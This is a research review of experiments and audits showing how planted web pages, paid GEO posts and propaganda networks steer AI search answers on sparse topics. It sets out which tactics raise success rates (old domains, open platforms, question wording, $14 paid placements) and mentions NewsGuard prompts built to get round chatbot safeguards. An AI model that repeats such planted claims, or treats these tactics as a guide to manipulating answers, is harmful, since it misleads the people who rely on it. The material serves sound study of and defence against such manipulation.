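Only tests on the open web include the ranking step, and the best-known one used a single page. In February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain posted an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never happened. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims as fact, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

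Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews copied the planted page almost word for word. ChatGPT also repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not, either because it rejected the page or because it hadn't found it yet. Germain also invented a list of traffic officers who were good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's summary described two of them as real.

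This anecdote shows that one person with one page can steer an answer in about a day, but not how often the method works, because a reporter whose page had no effect probably wouldn't have published a story. Germain also chose a topic that almost nobody searches for or writes about, so his success isn't evidence that the method works on well-documented subjects.

Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* later published a page that put her first in a more recent contest, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that his BBC story and several blog posts had strengthened his claim by repeating it, even though the story explained that it was false. One failure proves little, but it is what we would expect once a data void has begun to fill.

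By the time Gizmodo checked, Google no longer named any journalist, and ChatGPT, in response to follow-up questions, attributed the claim to a single misleading or humorous source. Journalists had by then published honest pages on a question that previously had none, much as they had for the search phrase "miserable failure".

### One page for each of 56 data voids

Guerra and colleagues ran a much larger test. They drafted 90 false claims and kept 56 on which ChatGPT could find little or nothing. These covered five subject areas and the five types of data void. The researchers then published a page of 700 to 1,000 words about each claim, with invented names and figures so they could recognize the material in an answer. Before publishing, they asked ChatGPT about 23 of the claims. It denied 17 and connected the other six to existing concepts.

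The researchers put 20 pages on a domain that was more than six years old and already had links from other sites. They put another 21 on new sites they submitted to Google by hand, and 15 on new sites they left for search engines to discover. Twenty-five days after launch, they collected answers from ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They asked each system about each claim in neutral, excited and skeptical tones, which produced 504 answers.

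The researchers counted an answer as a success if it cited the planted page, used its content without a link, or merely listed it as a source. Overall, 31% of the answers succeeded, nearly all by citing the page. None of the 135 answers about the unsubmitted pages succeeded, and excluding them raises the success rate to 42.3%. The table shows the rate for each system.

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
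|---|---|---|---|
| Old domain | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Visibility had the strongest effect of the factors tested. Compared with the average across the three visibility levels, the odds ratio was 17.5 for the old domain, 3.4 for the submitted sites and 0.02 for the unsubmitted ones, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The unsubmitted pages all failed, which lowers the average and inflates the other two ratios. It is more useful to compare those two directly, which shows that a page on the old domain had about five times the odds of success of a page on a submitted new site.

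The old domain had a very large advantage on Gemini, which searches with Google, but none on ChatGPT. The sites carried different claims, so some of this pattern may come from the claims themselves.

The type of void also mattered, with an odds ratio of 3.57 for breaking news and 0.29 for questions that assumed a conspiracy, a twelvefold difference. All nine answers about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi cited the planted page, which presented the jackets as coordinated political branding. The planted page about governments using 5G towers to push people into rural areas was also on the old domain, but none of the nine answers on that topic cited it.

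Guerra and colleagues suggest that breaking-news pages benefit from being recent and that loaded questions may trigger safeguards. Alternatively, the models may have learned about 5G conspiracy theories in training and so judged the new one unlikely to be true. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

News coverage of the summit did not protect against steering, because none of it had explained the jackets. To test whether the amount of coverage mattered, the researchers also planted a false claim linking an acrylic-nail company to the heavily covered Epstein files. Only one of nine answers used that page, compared with 29% for all pages on submitted new sites. Extensive coverage may make steering harder, but this test used only one claim, and the claim was absurd.

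After the researchers accounted for all these factors, nearly 37% of the remaining variation came from differences between voids. Some still unknown feature of a question makes it easier or harder to exploit.

### What writers and users could change

Improving the planted pages had no detectable effect. In a separate analysis of ChatGPT's searches on difficult research questions, Guerra and colleagues found that pages with accurate technical terms or statistics had about twice the odds of being retrieved. They therefore gave 46 of their planted pages these two features, along with citations, an early summary and safety advice, and left all five out of the other ten. Their test rules out a doubling or halving of the odds relative to the average, but not a smaller effect.

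This fits the idea that GEO matters mostly on crowded topics, though the comparison is limited by having only ten plain pages.

The planted pages' success rate varied little with the user's tone. It was 34% for excited questions, 31% for neutral ones and 28% for skeptical ones, differences small enough to be chance. The choice of system had no detectable effect overall, because Gemini's high rate on the old domain offset its low rate on the new sites. Using more of the planted page's wording in a question seemed to raise the success rate. When the researchers added two phrases from the page to each neutral question, ChatGPT's rate rose from 29% to 39%, and the rates on the other two systems rose by less. Promoters may therefore gain by teaching people what to ask.

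Skeptical questions made warnings more common. Of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, 40 (26.8%) warned or expressed doubt about it. The share was 16% for neutral questions and 41% for skeptical ones. Gemini added a warning to only one of its 18 answers to neutral questions.

The 31% success rate includes answers that cited a page alongside a warning not to trust it. Only 109 of the 504 answers (22%) cited or used the planted material without any warning, which is a better estimate of how often a single page steered the answer.

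Guerra and colleagues did not plant pages on well-documented topics, so their results can't show how much harder it would be to steer answers on them. They point out that such a test could raise ethical problems. A false page about vaccines might hurt someone, whereas an invented fact about red aircraft is unlikely to.

### An invented concept, an invented product and an existing debate

Liu and colleagues came closer to making that comparison. In April 2026, they published 27 articles on nine public platforms, including blogging and video sites, and every day questioned ten AI search systems from China and the United States. A third of the articles described the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented method for managing spacecraft fuel. Another third promoted an invented split keyboard. The rest argued about whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years, a question with plenty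 of existing discussion.

Each planted article contained markers, which are invented phrases or numbers whose reuse in an answer can be traced. Over the first seven days, 17.5% of 1,004 answers linked to at least one planted article (the citation rate), and 7.5% contained at least one marker in their text, with or without a link (the marker rate).

Some systems find new pages later than others, so the researchers also calculated both rates using only answers from the day a system first cited one of their articles on the subject.

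| Subject | Systems that cited an article | Citation rate after first citation | Marker rate after first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion with existing discussion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These results follow the order expected from the claim about sparse topics. Including the systems that never cited an article makes the contrast even larger. If the 1,004 answers were split evenly among the three subjects, about 39% of answers on the concept cited a planted article, compared with 9% for the product and 5% for the opinion.

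However, each rate in the table is an average over a different group of systems. The concept's figure includes Grok, which cited the articles in 93.7% of its answers after the first citation but never cited those on the other two subjects. Comparing results within one system avoids this problem. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had a citation rate of 85.7% for the concept and 25.7% for the keyboard. Its marker rate was 65.7% for the concept and 2.9% for the keyboard. Perplexity's citation rate was 37.1% for the concept and 11.4% for the opinion.

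Alibaba's Qwen was the only exception to the pattern among the systems that allow a comparison. It never cited the articles about the concept, but it had a citation rate of 57.1% for the keyboard and 28.6% for the opinion.

A more serious problem is that Liu and colleagues tested only one subject of each kind. They also asked different kinds of questions, requesting definitions and uses of the concept, advice on buying the keyboard, and a judgment about programmers. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of existing coverage from the effects of the subject and the kind of question.

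The invented keyboard did much worse than the invented concept, although neither had any honest pages under its name. This is because somebody choosing a keyboard can get a good answer from the many pages about real ones, whereas only the planted pages explain what the Cactus Gravity Protocol is. An invented name therefore doesn't make a topic sparse if the question can be answered without the name.

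The low marker rates show that planted articles also compete with other pages after being cited, because an answer can link to a planted article but take its content from elsewhere. For the keyboard, 31 answers cited an article but only four contained a marker. Counting markers may have missed some influence, since an article can push an answer toward one side of a debate without the answer repeating any invented number.

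### Ten more invented topics

Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with ten new topics, all fictitious, including a snack shop, a television show, a toy and a photography project. They published three posts on each topic and collected 210 answers per topic over seven days. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation and at least one marker. Across all 2,100 answers, the citation rate was 32.4% and the marker rate was 28.8%.

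The citation rate ranged from zero for a scented storage box to 58.1% for the photography project. The researchers think the storage box failed because AI systems misread its name and searched for something else. If so, odd names have a drawback that the simple theory leaves out. DeepSeek cited none of the posts on any topic, so on some systems an outsider can fail to influence answers even when little else has been written about the topic.

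These topics were all new, so the test can't compare sparse topics with well-documented ones, but it gives some support to the explanation for the keyboard's poor results. The three consumer products (the storage box, the toy and a smart door latch) had a combined citation rate of 15%, compared with 40% for the other seven topics. Without the storage box, the rate for products was still only 23%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't design the test to compare products with other topics.

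### More posts and deleted posts

Planting more articles increased citations, but citations grew much less than the number of articles did. Liu and colleagues invented six products, such as a battery backpack and a targeting helmet, and published one to 20 articles about each on Sohu, a Chinese publishing platform. They then asked all ten AI systems five questions about each product.

| Articles | Citations |
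|---|---|
| 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 80 |
| 15 | 98 |
| 20 | 128 |

Publishing 20 times as many articles produced 5.3 times as many citations, and even that figure overstates the gain in steered answers. If the researchers asked each of the five questions once on each of the ten systems, they got 50 answers, so some answers must have cited several of the 20 articles. A second link helps an outsider little when the answer already repeats the claim.

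Each number of articles was also tested on a different product and at a different time, and some products may have been easier to promote than others. Citations rose from 24 with one article to 61 with two, then barely changed up to five, which suggests that these differences mattered. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles about the six products. Still, the overall pattern resembles the laboratory results in which the first planted document usually had the most effect.

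To test what happens when planted pages disappear, the researchers deleted the 27 articles from the first experiment after day 11 and kept asking questions until day 15. Citations on the opinion topic had stopped by day 12, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept when the test ended. The systems may have been using cached copies or an outdated index. Taking down a false page may therefore not correct the answer right away, even in AI search.

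### Where a page has to be

In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, where articles were posted mattered more than how many were posted. The researchers wrote pairs of matched articles giving conflicting accounts of five little-known travel destinations. They put one article from each pair on a publishing platform that AI systems often cited and the other on a site that those systems rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform appeared in an answer first. Among the other sites, the best result took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site received no citations within a week.

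This seems to conflict with the results of Guerra and colleagues, whose pages often succeeded on sites they ran themselves. But their pages had more than three weeks to be discovered, and they took steps to get the successful ones into Google's index. Almost no other pages addressed their questions, whereas the WordPress posts were about a real place and competed with a matched article on a stronger platform.

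Both sets of results make sense if a page can influence an AI system's answers only when it is somewhere the system's search tool already searches. An old domain, a frequently cited platform or a submission to Google can each put it there. Germain's page fits too, since he put it on a website he already had. Otherwise, a page can be the only one on its subject and still have no influence, as happened with the 15 unsubmitted pages.

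Under the formula, one planted page is enough for a question that no other page answers, but only if the system can find that page. Making a page findable takes work even when it has no competitors.

Liu and colleagues found, however, that an outsider can post on somebody else's well-established site instead of owning an old domain, so the cost may be low. On average, 8.2 of the ten sites that each AI system cited most accepted posts from ordinary users. When the researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms, 15 had low or medium barriers to both, and 18 either published posts within minutes or had no visible review.

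Some platforms were much stricter. Reddit required new users to build up a record and often deleted posts, and Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, required authors to have at least a thousand followers. Such rules make steering harder without any action by the AI company. But the company doesn't control them, and the platforms have little reason to consider how a chatbot might use a post about a fictional keyboard.

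An outsider who wants to steer the same answer on every AI system also has to post on several platforms, even if nobody else has written about the question. On average, two systems shared only about a fifth of the sites on their combined top-20 lists. Systems also cited their owners' sites more than other systems did. ByteDance's sites received 25.9% of Doubao's citations, 13.5 times their share on the other systems.

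### A purchase for $14

Outsiders can also pay others to do the posting. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that advertised services to make clients more visible in AI answers, or closely related marketing. They bought one provider's cheapest option for $14 to promote an invented imaging technique called PedoSAT. Twenty-eight minutes after the payment, the provider had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms, for about $1.08 each. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the invented details.

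The provider used accounts that had already posted about unrelated businesses. Restrictions on new accounts are much less of an obstacle to a company that owns old ones, and it can spread the cost of maintaining them over many clients. A single campaign therefore costs less than one person's experiment would suggest.

The purchase is a single case, and the researchers confirmed a result on only one AI system. PedoSAT had no competitors, so the $14 price doesn't show what it would cost to promote a real product. Companies advertised regular service at much higher prices, from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in China and from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-speaking market. Those prices include work such as monitoring AI answers, so the difference doesn't measure the extra cost of a crowded topic.

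The academic experiments were also inexpensive. Guerra and colleagues spent $1,080 on their whole study, or about $19 per data void, presumably not counting their own time. Neither study estimates the cost of steering an answer that many honest pages already support, so their results don't allow a comparison of the two costs.

### Other invented subjects

Marketing companies have run similar tests, but they give less detail about their methods and have a commercial interest in the results. Makosiewicz (2025) describes one by Ahrefs, which sells SEO software, in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*. He created a website for an imaginary maker of luxury paperweights called Xarumei, then spread three conflicting stories about it. Almost every AI tool he tested used some of the false information.

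According to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*, Gemini and Google's AI Mode at first didn't treat the fake brand Xarumei as real, although Google and Bing had indexed its website weeks earlier. After stories about the brand appeared on Medium and Reddit, both systems repeated the claim that its founder ran a workshop in Portland with nine employees. Getting a page indexed may therefore not be enough, and a claim may also need to appear on a site that the system gives more weight.

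The Medium article was especially effective. It was written as a fake investigation that debunked some obvious falsehoods from another planted story before adding its own. The laboratory text about *The O.C.* used a similar tactic when it dismissed accurate sources as outdated, and the Medium article's success suggests that this tactic can also work on live systems.

Makosiewicz concludes that AI answers adopt the most detailed story, even over the company's official version. Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* objects that Xarumei had no official brand website, and that the test showed which content AI platforms favor rather than whether they could be fooled. The objection is a good one because a real company's website has a history and links from customers and reporters, whereas everything about Xarumei came from the same experiment. The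 result is therefore evidence about subjects with no prior coverage, but not strong evidence of how well an established brand could defend itself.

Researchers have planted medical falsehoods too. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes how a team made up a condition called "bixonimania" and wrote about it in two fake preprints, which are papers that haven't been peer reviewed. In April 2024, chatbots including Microsoft's Copilot treated the condition as real. Osmanovic Thunström, one of the people behind the test, had not expected preprints to have so much influence. Preprint servers are another kind of site whose reputation can make an author's claims more credible, and readers may trust them more than blogs.

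Nearly all these tests use invented subjects. In its *Negative GEO Experiment*, for example, Reboot Online planted claims about a fictional man named Fred Brazeal. Inventing the subject makes it easy to trace a claim to its source and avoids harming a real person or business. But it also means that most of the field evidence covers questions where steering should be easiest, with very little from well-documented topics for comparison.

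### Crowded categories and newer models

In a few tests, people have tried to get AI search to recommend an invented product that the user didn't mention. This is harder in principle because the system can recommend real products instead. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a Reddit comment of a few sentences that praised a fake dating app named SilverPath. Asked for the best dating apps for divorced men over 50, a language model recommended SilverPath and linked to the discussion. There are many real dating apps, but the question was narrow and the comment used almost the same words.

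*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) measured how often planted content works, which a single success can't show. In laboratory tests of 12 models, the researchers altered pages that the models read before recommending a product. Replacing a page's text with an invented review got a fake brand recommended 78% of the time on average. Changing the brand name in a real page worked 38% of the time, and adding one promotional paragraph worked 25% of the time. Some product categories were easier to influence than others, whichever method the researchers used.

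Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed from most of the other models. It recommended the fake brand in 24% of tests with the invented review and 47% with the altered real page, possibly because it is better at filtering out text that looks artificial. If so, newer models may resist cheap, mass-produced pages but remain vulnerable to a false detail in an otherwise genuine page. An outsider would then need better pages, which would raise the cost of steering answers on both sparse and crowded topics.

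## Studies of promotion, propaganda and scams found in real answers

Researchers who plant their own pages usually pick questions that nobody else has answered, so the results of propagandists, advertisers and scammers, who choose targets for their own purposes, are a better test of whether steering succeeds mainly on sparse topics. Much of the Russian propaganda found in AI answers concerns sparse topics, and the same seems true of fake shops. But the one large commercial operation that researchers have traced promotes goods such as bicycles and face masks, which already have plenty of honest pages about them.

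### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network, which copies Russian state media. Analysts prompted the chatbots about each claim in three ways: asking neutrally whether it was true ("innocent"), assuming that it was ("leading"), and trying to make the chatbot produce misinformation ("malign"), sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

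Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles that spread false claims. When the analysts asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. The app had never been available in Ukraine.

NewsGuard's later figures don't show a clear trend. In May 2025, chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, counting answers that took no position as failures (NewsGuard, *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*, 2025). The equivalent figure in March was 52%, but NewsGuard may have tested different claims. Sadeghi writes that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites by then but still repeated the same stories from other Russian propaganda sources. Blocking a list of sites evidently does little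 when the sites only copy material available elsewhere.

A broader audit in August 2025 covered false claims in the news. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of answers containing false information had risen from 18% to 35% in a year. Part of the rise may come from chatbots answering more questions, since in 2024 most declined those about news and politics.

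The newest results are better. In July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR, the American public radio network, tested six chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked a neutral and a leading question about each story and used no malign prompts. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed one of its own historic monasteries.

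NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which hardly any other audit does. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. By that standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google objected that the test questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That is probably true, and if so, these failures reach few people. But rarely asked questions are also likely to have the fewest honest pages, which would make the failures easy to cause.

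NewsGuard sells data to AI companies, so it has an interest in these results. Working with NPR gives some protection against bias, because NPR's reporters coded the answers themselves, though they relied on NewsGuard's fact-checks. The chatbots did much better in the test with NPR than in NewsGuard's own earlier tests.

### A second look at the same network

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On April 22, 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

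Three of the 13 prompts asked about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, five came from NewsGuard's report, and five closely followed obscure claims in Pravda articles, such as details about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The table shows which prompts led to Pravda links.

| Kind of prompt | Answers | Answers that linked to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
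| NewsGuard's prompts | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims from Pravda articles | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the Pravda network because of data voids. They would expect its links to appear for every kind of prompt if the network had "groomed" AI models by flooding the web with enough text to influence them generally.

The pattern fits the claim about sparse topics, but the evidence is thin. Nearly all the links came from Copilot, and only three prompts represented well-covered subjects. The prompts on obscure subjects also resembled the wording of Pravda articles, which would help a search engine find those articles even if other sources existed. Guerra and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put phrases from their planted pages into their questions.

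The false answers and the Pravda links also mostly came from different chatbots. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21 false answers, and only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as support. For the other 17, the chatbots may have found the claim on another site, learned it in training, or made up an answer. Alyukov and colleagues consider invention unlikely, partly because several chatbots supported the same claims, but they didn't test for it.

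### Why one audit found 33% and the other 5%

The choice of prompts explains a good deal of the gap. Malign prompts, which were designed to elicit false claims, produced 150 of NewsGuard's 450 answers. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim. Sadeghi told the German broadcaster DW that innocent and leading prompts also drew out false information, but that malign prompts drew out more. NewsGuard's overall rate therefore doesn't show how often someone who asked in good faith would be misled.

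In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the three styles on the grounds that they cover the full range of real users, including propagandists who want a chatbot to write for them. This is a reasonable way to test a chatbot's safeguards but a poor way to measure steering, because a person who asks for propaganda can get it from a model that has never read a planted page.

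Scoring also affected the results. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also tested fewer chatbots, and three of their 13 prompts were about claims that most chatbots could easily reject.

The two audits found similar rates of links to Pravda articles, which appeared in about 12% of the answers in NewsGuard's audit and 11% of the answers to the ten narrower prompts in the other. They differ mostly in how often the chatbots endorsed a false claim.

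### A void and a campaign together

The two explanations in dispute, a propaganda campaign and a lack of reliable coverage, are partly compatible. The story of the Danish pilot "Jepp Hansen" needed both. Without the Russian reports, a chatbot would have had nothing to repeat, and with a few honest ones, it might well have rejected the claim. Both sides accept some of this. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, writes that misinformation sites are often the only news AI models can access. Sadeghi likewise reports that every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly identified the massacre in Bucha, Ukraine, which journalists covered in many languages, as a Russian atrocity.

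The pattern in the prompts also doesn't show whether the Pravda network was meant to influence AI. Its links appear only in answers to obscure prompts, which we would expect in either case. A network that copies everything should fail where it meets strong competition and succeed on questions that nobody else covers, without having to choose those questions in advance. A deliberate flood would produce the same pattern if it worked only where answers are easy to steer.

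Alyukov and colleagues make a better argument about intent, which is that an operation designed to exploit voids should concentrate on neglected topics, while this network translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. NewsGuard infers intent from the network's tiny audience, since one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, but a site without readers may just have failed. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But the French government agency Viginum identifies a Crimean web company, not Dougan, as the network's administrator, and Alyukov and colleagues note that such campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

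Intent matters more for assigning blame than for estimating cost. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, almost all copied automatically. Once that system is running, it costs almost nothing extra when its articles happen to shape an AI's answer to another obscure question.

Small countries are an obvious target for steering AI answers. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examines questions about a referendum in Iceland and finds that trustworthy Icelandic material on many of them was scarce or missing. The researchers warn that someone could flood the web before such a vote, but don't report that anyone did.

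Governments also spend money trying to influence answers on heavily documented subjects. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank, paid for by Israel, whose website published a hundred reports in nine days to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. An advertising firm that had received nearly a million dollars through government subcontracts built the site. Few subjects have more written about them than Israel, so the campaign shows that sponsors will pay to go after a difficult target, but the article gives no evidence that any chatbot's answers changed.

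### A network of paid articles

*GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with the people who publish the pages, whereas propaganda audits start with false claims and look for them in answers. The researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese vendor of generative engine optimization (GEO). The articles appeared on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts text, and on 360kuai, a news platform, which gave the researchers two accounts that had definitely published paid articles.

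They then used the clients' names to find more accounts. A language model picked out brand names from the titles of everything the two accounts had posted, and the researchers kept the names that ordinary writers rarely mention. They searched for these on Bilibili, 360kuai and Baijiahao, the publishing platform of the search company Baidu. An account counted as part of the network if it had been active since 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination, such as promoting several clients, sharing titles with another account, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. Each new account could supply more names to search for.

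The search led to 3,755 accounts. Tang and colleagues collected and analyzed the articles of 1,985 of them and classified 466,357 articles as paid promotion, which they call placements. Only the two articles they bought are certain to be paid; the rest are inferred. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample of 153 articles. In a separate check of 72 accounts, the rule accepted 60 of the 65 that a reviewer considered part of the network, but also five of the seven considered ordinary. Seven accounts are too few to estimate how often the rule accepts ordinary accounts, but the total probably includes some. The search also missed many accounts, including about a third of those it could have found on Bilibili.

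Few people read these accounts, and the typical one on Bilibili had nine followers. Most had published promotion from the start, and many used names that sounded like those of news outlets or experts. As Chinese assistants added web search, the accounts moved to "listicles", articles that rank products or recommend one in answer to a shopper's question. Listicles rose from 16% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

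About 96% of the placements for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary commerce, mainly consumer goods, health products, financial services, beauty and education. In earlier studies of Chinese search spam, ordinary commerce made up at most about a fifth, and gambling, counterfeits and unlicensed pharmacies were common. The sellers in this network were therefore competing in markets where thousands of honest pages already compared products, presumably because those markets have the most customers.

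### Did the articles work?

Tang and colleagues next asked nine AI assistants the kind of question these articles are written to answer, such as which brand of liver pill is good. For nine questions about product and service categories, the assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. Known network accounts had written 4.5% of them. Including pages whose title or byline matched the network's raises the share to 7.2%. Including every page that named the client raises it to 20%, but that figure includes genuine reviews and news. The true share is probably between 4.5% and 20%.

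The table shows each assistant's results for these nine questions. The second column uses the middle definition. The leader is a well-known or frequently recommended competitor outside the network.

| Assistant | Cited pages from the network | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 22% | 74% | 52% |
| Metaso | 8% | 69% | 62% |
| 360 AI Search | 7% | 44% | 48% |
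| Google AI Mode | 5% | 26% | 96% |
| Gemini | 4% | 59% | 70% |
| Google AI Overviews | 3% | 44% | 70% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 2% | 26% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 2% | 33% | 48% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 26% | 59% |

Assistants that cited the network more often also tended to name its clients more often. A second test covered 14 other clients with long-running campaigns. Eight assistants named the client in 52% of 334 answers and the category leader in 68%. With only 14 questions, that gap could be due to chance. The researchers tested older ChatGPT and Gemini models through programming interfaces, so those results may not match what users of the current apps see.

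These figures are associations, although it is impressive that a little-known brand appeared three-quarters as often as the market leader. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the same brands without the articles. A company that can afford months of promotion may also advertise, sell well and get real reviews. An assistant that searches the Chinese web thoroughly would find both the paid articles and the genuine coverage, and that alone could produce the pattern in the table. Answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited a page that mentioned it and 15% of the time otherwise, but the cited page could be genuine coverage.

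In the second test, assistants were no more likely to name clients with more promotional placements, and the same was true in a separate test of 40 clients. The client's category mattered far more. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation and home storage devices, and in at most 17% in four others, including cat food and air conditioners. Tang and colleagues couldn't explain the difference between categories.

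Assistants named the client in 54% of answers in categories with a dominant leader and in 47% elsewhere, a difference that could easily be chance, so strong competition did not appear to keep new brands out. A recommendation can include several brands, so a new one can appear without replacing the leader. The majority count in the simple theory doesn't apply to such answers, and honest pages about other brands may offer less protection than honest pages that contradict a false claim.

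This makes the results hard to classify. Many independent sources cover the question "Which road bike should I buy?", but hardly any may cover a minor bicycle brand. When an assistant recommends that brand, most of the system's information about it may come from the brand's own articles. A promoter can therefore exploit the lack of information about one product, even in a category that looks well documented.

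One of the network's clients was a bicycle brand. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles about it, many of which ranked it first in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Baidu's Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers about the best road-bike brands, and so did Gemini in its own answer. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. The articles would have cost about $1,300 at the $1.08 per post that Liu and colleagues paid in their $14 purchase, but the client's actual bill is unknown.

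Honest records seemed to limit the network's influence. Tang and colleagues asked whether a stock-advisory company, one of the network's clients, was reliable. The network had published articles defending the company, and a fifth of the answers cited at least one of them. Still, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that regulators had penalized the company. By contrast, when they asked which GEO vendor was best, 21 of 25 answers named a vendor that advertised through the network. Independent reviews of GEO vendors are probably scarce, because the trade is new and its vendors are experts at publishing about themselves.

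### A television exposé and its effects

On March 15, 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights program showed a GEO service taking only days to get major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind. Like the SilverPath dating app, the product was invented but belonged to a real category.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced a campaign against the misuse of AI on April 30. Its second bulletin, on September 2, named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. Chinese law already required advertisements to be identifiable as advertisements, so regulators didn't have to prove that an article was false. Even an accurate article can break that rule if a company secretly paid for it.

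After the broadcast, the network kept publishing but changed the style of its titles. The television program had used ranked lists as its example, and titles offering a ranked list fell from 50% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Titles built around a shopper's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts that published placements each month didn't fall.

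The bicycle campaign abruptly moved away from rankings in the first days of September. Of its 80 placements that month, 71 were not rankings. Many called existing rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" position, much as the planted Medium article about Xarumei debunked other falsehoods before adding its own. The timing fits the regulator's second bulletin, but Tang and colleagues can't show that the bulletin caused the change. They argue that the changes make individual articles a poor basis for detection, and recommend looking at how accounts behave together.

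### Fake shops and support lines

A false answer can lead a shopper to give card details to a thief. In November 2026, Podqi, a company that sells brand protection, published a test of three chatbots using questions about 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the testers asked where to buy each brand, whether it shipped abroad and what its regional websites were. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. These sites impersonated real shops, used the names of defunct shops or sold knockoffs.

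Overall, 57% of the answers that showed a risky site recommended it, 34% listed it without comment, and 9% warned the shopper. ChatGPT warned shoppers most often, in 24% of such answers.

Smaller brands fared worst, and questions about regional websites were especially likely to bring up a risky site. Both findings fit the claim about sparse topics. Thousands of pages link to the real site of a company like Birkenstock, while the only pages about a small label may be its own. If someone asks for that label's Danish site and none exists, a fake shop with a Danish address may be the closest match.

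But Podqi measured the size of each brand, not the number of honest pages about it. Small companies may also attract more counterfeit shops because they have less money to get those shops taken down. The owner of a fake shop may have built it for people who use ordinary search engines or click on ads, rather than to steer AI answers. Podqi also profits when retailers worry about impersonation, which is a reason to want an independent test before relying on its exact percentages.

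Even a well-known brand can leave a gap in the available sources when its website closes. Landymore also cites Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, which found that ChatGPT recommended copies of the defunct websites of well-known brands. People still ask about these brands, but the real shops are no longer online to compete with the copies. Outdated search terms leave a similar gap. Ask Silver, too, has a commercial interest in the problem.

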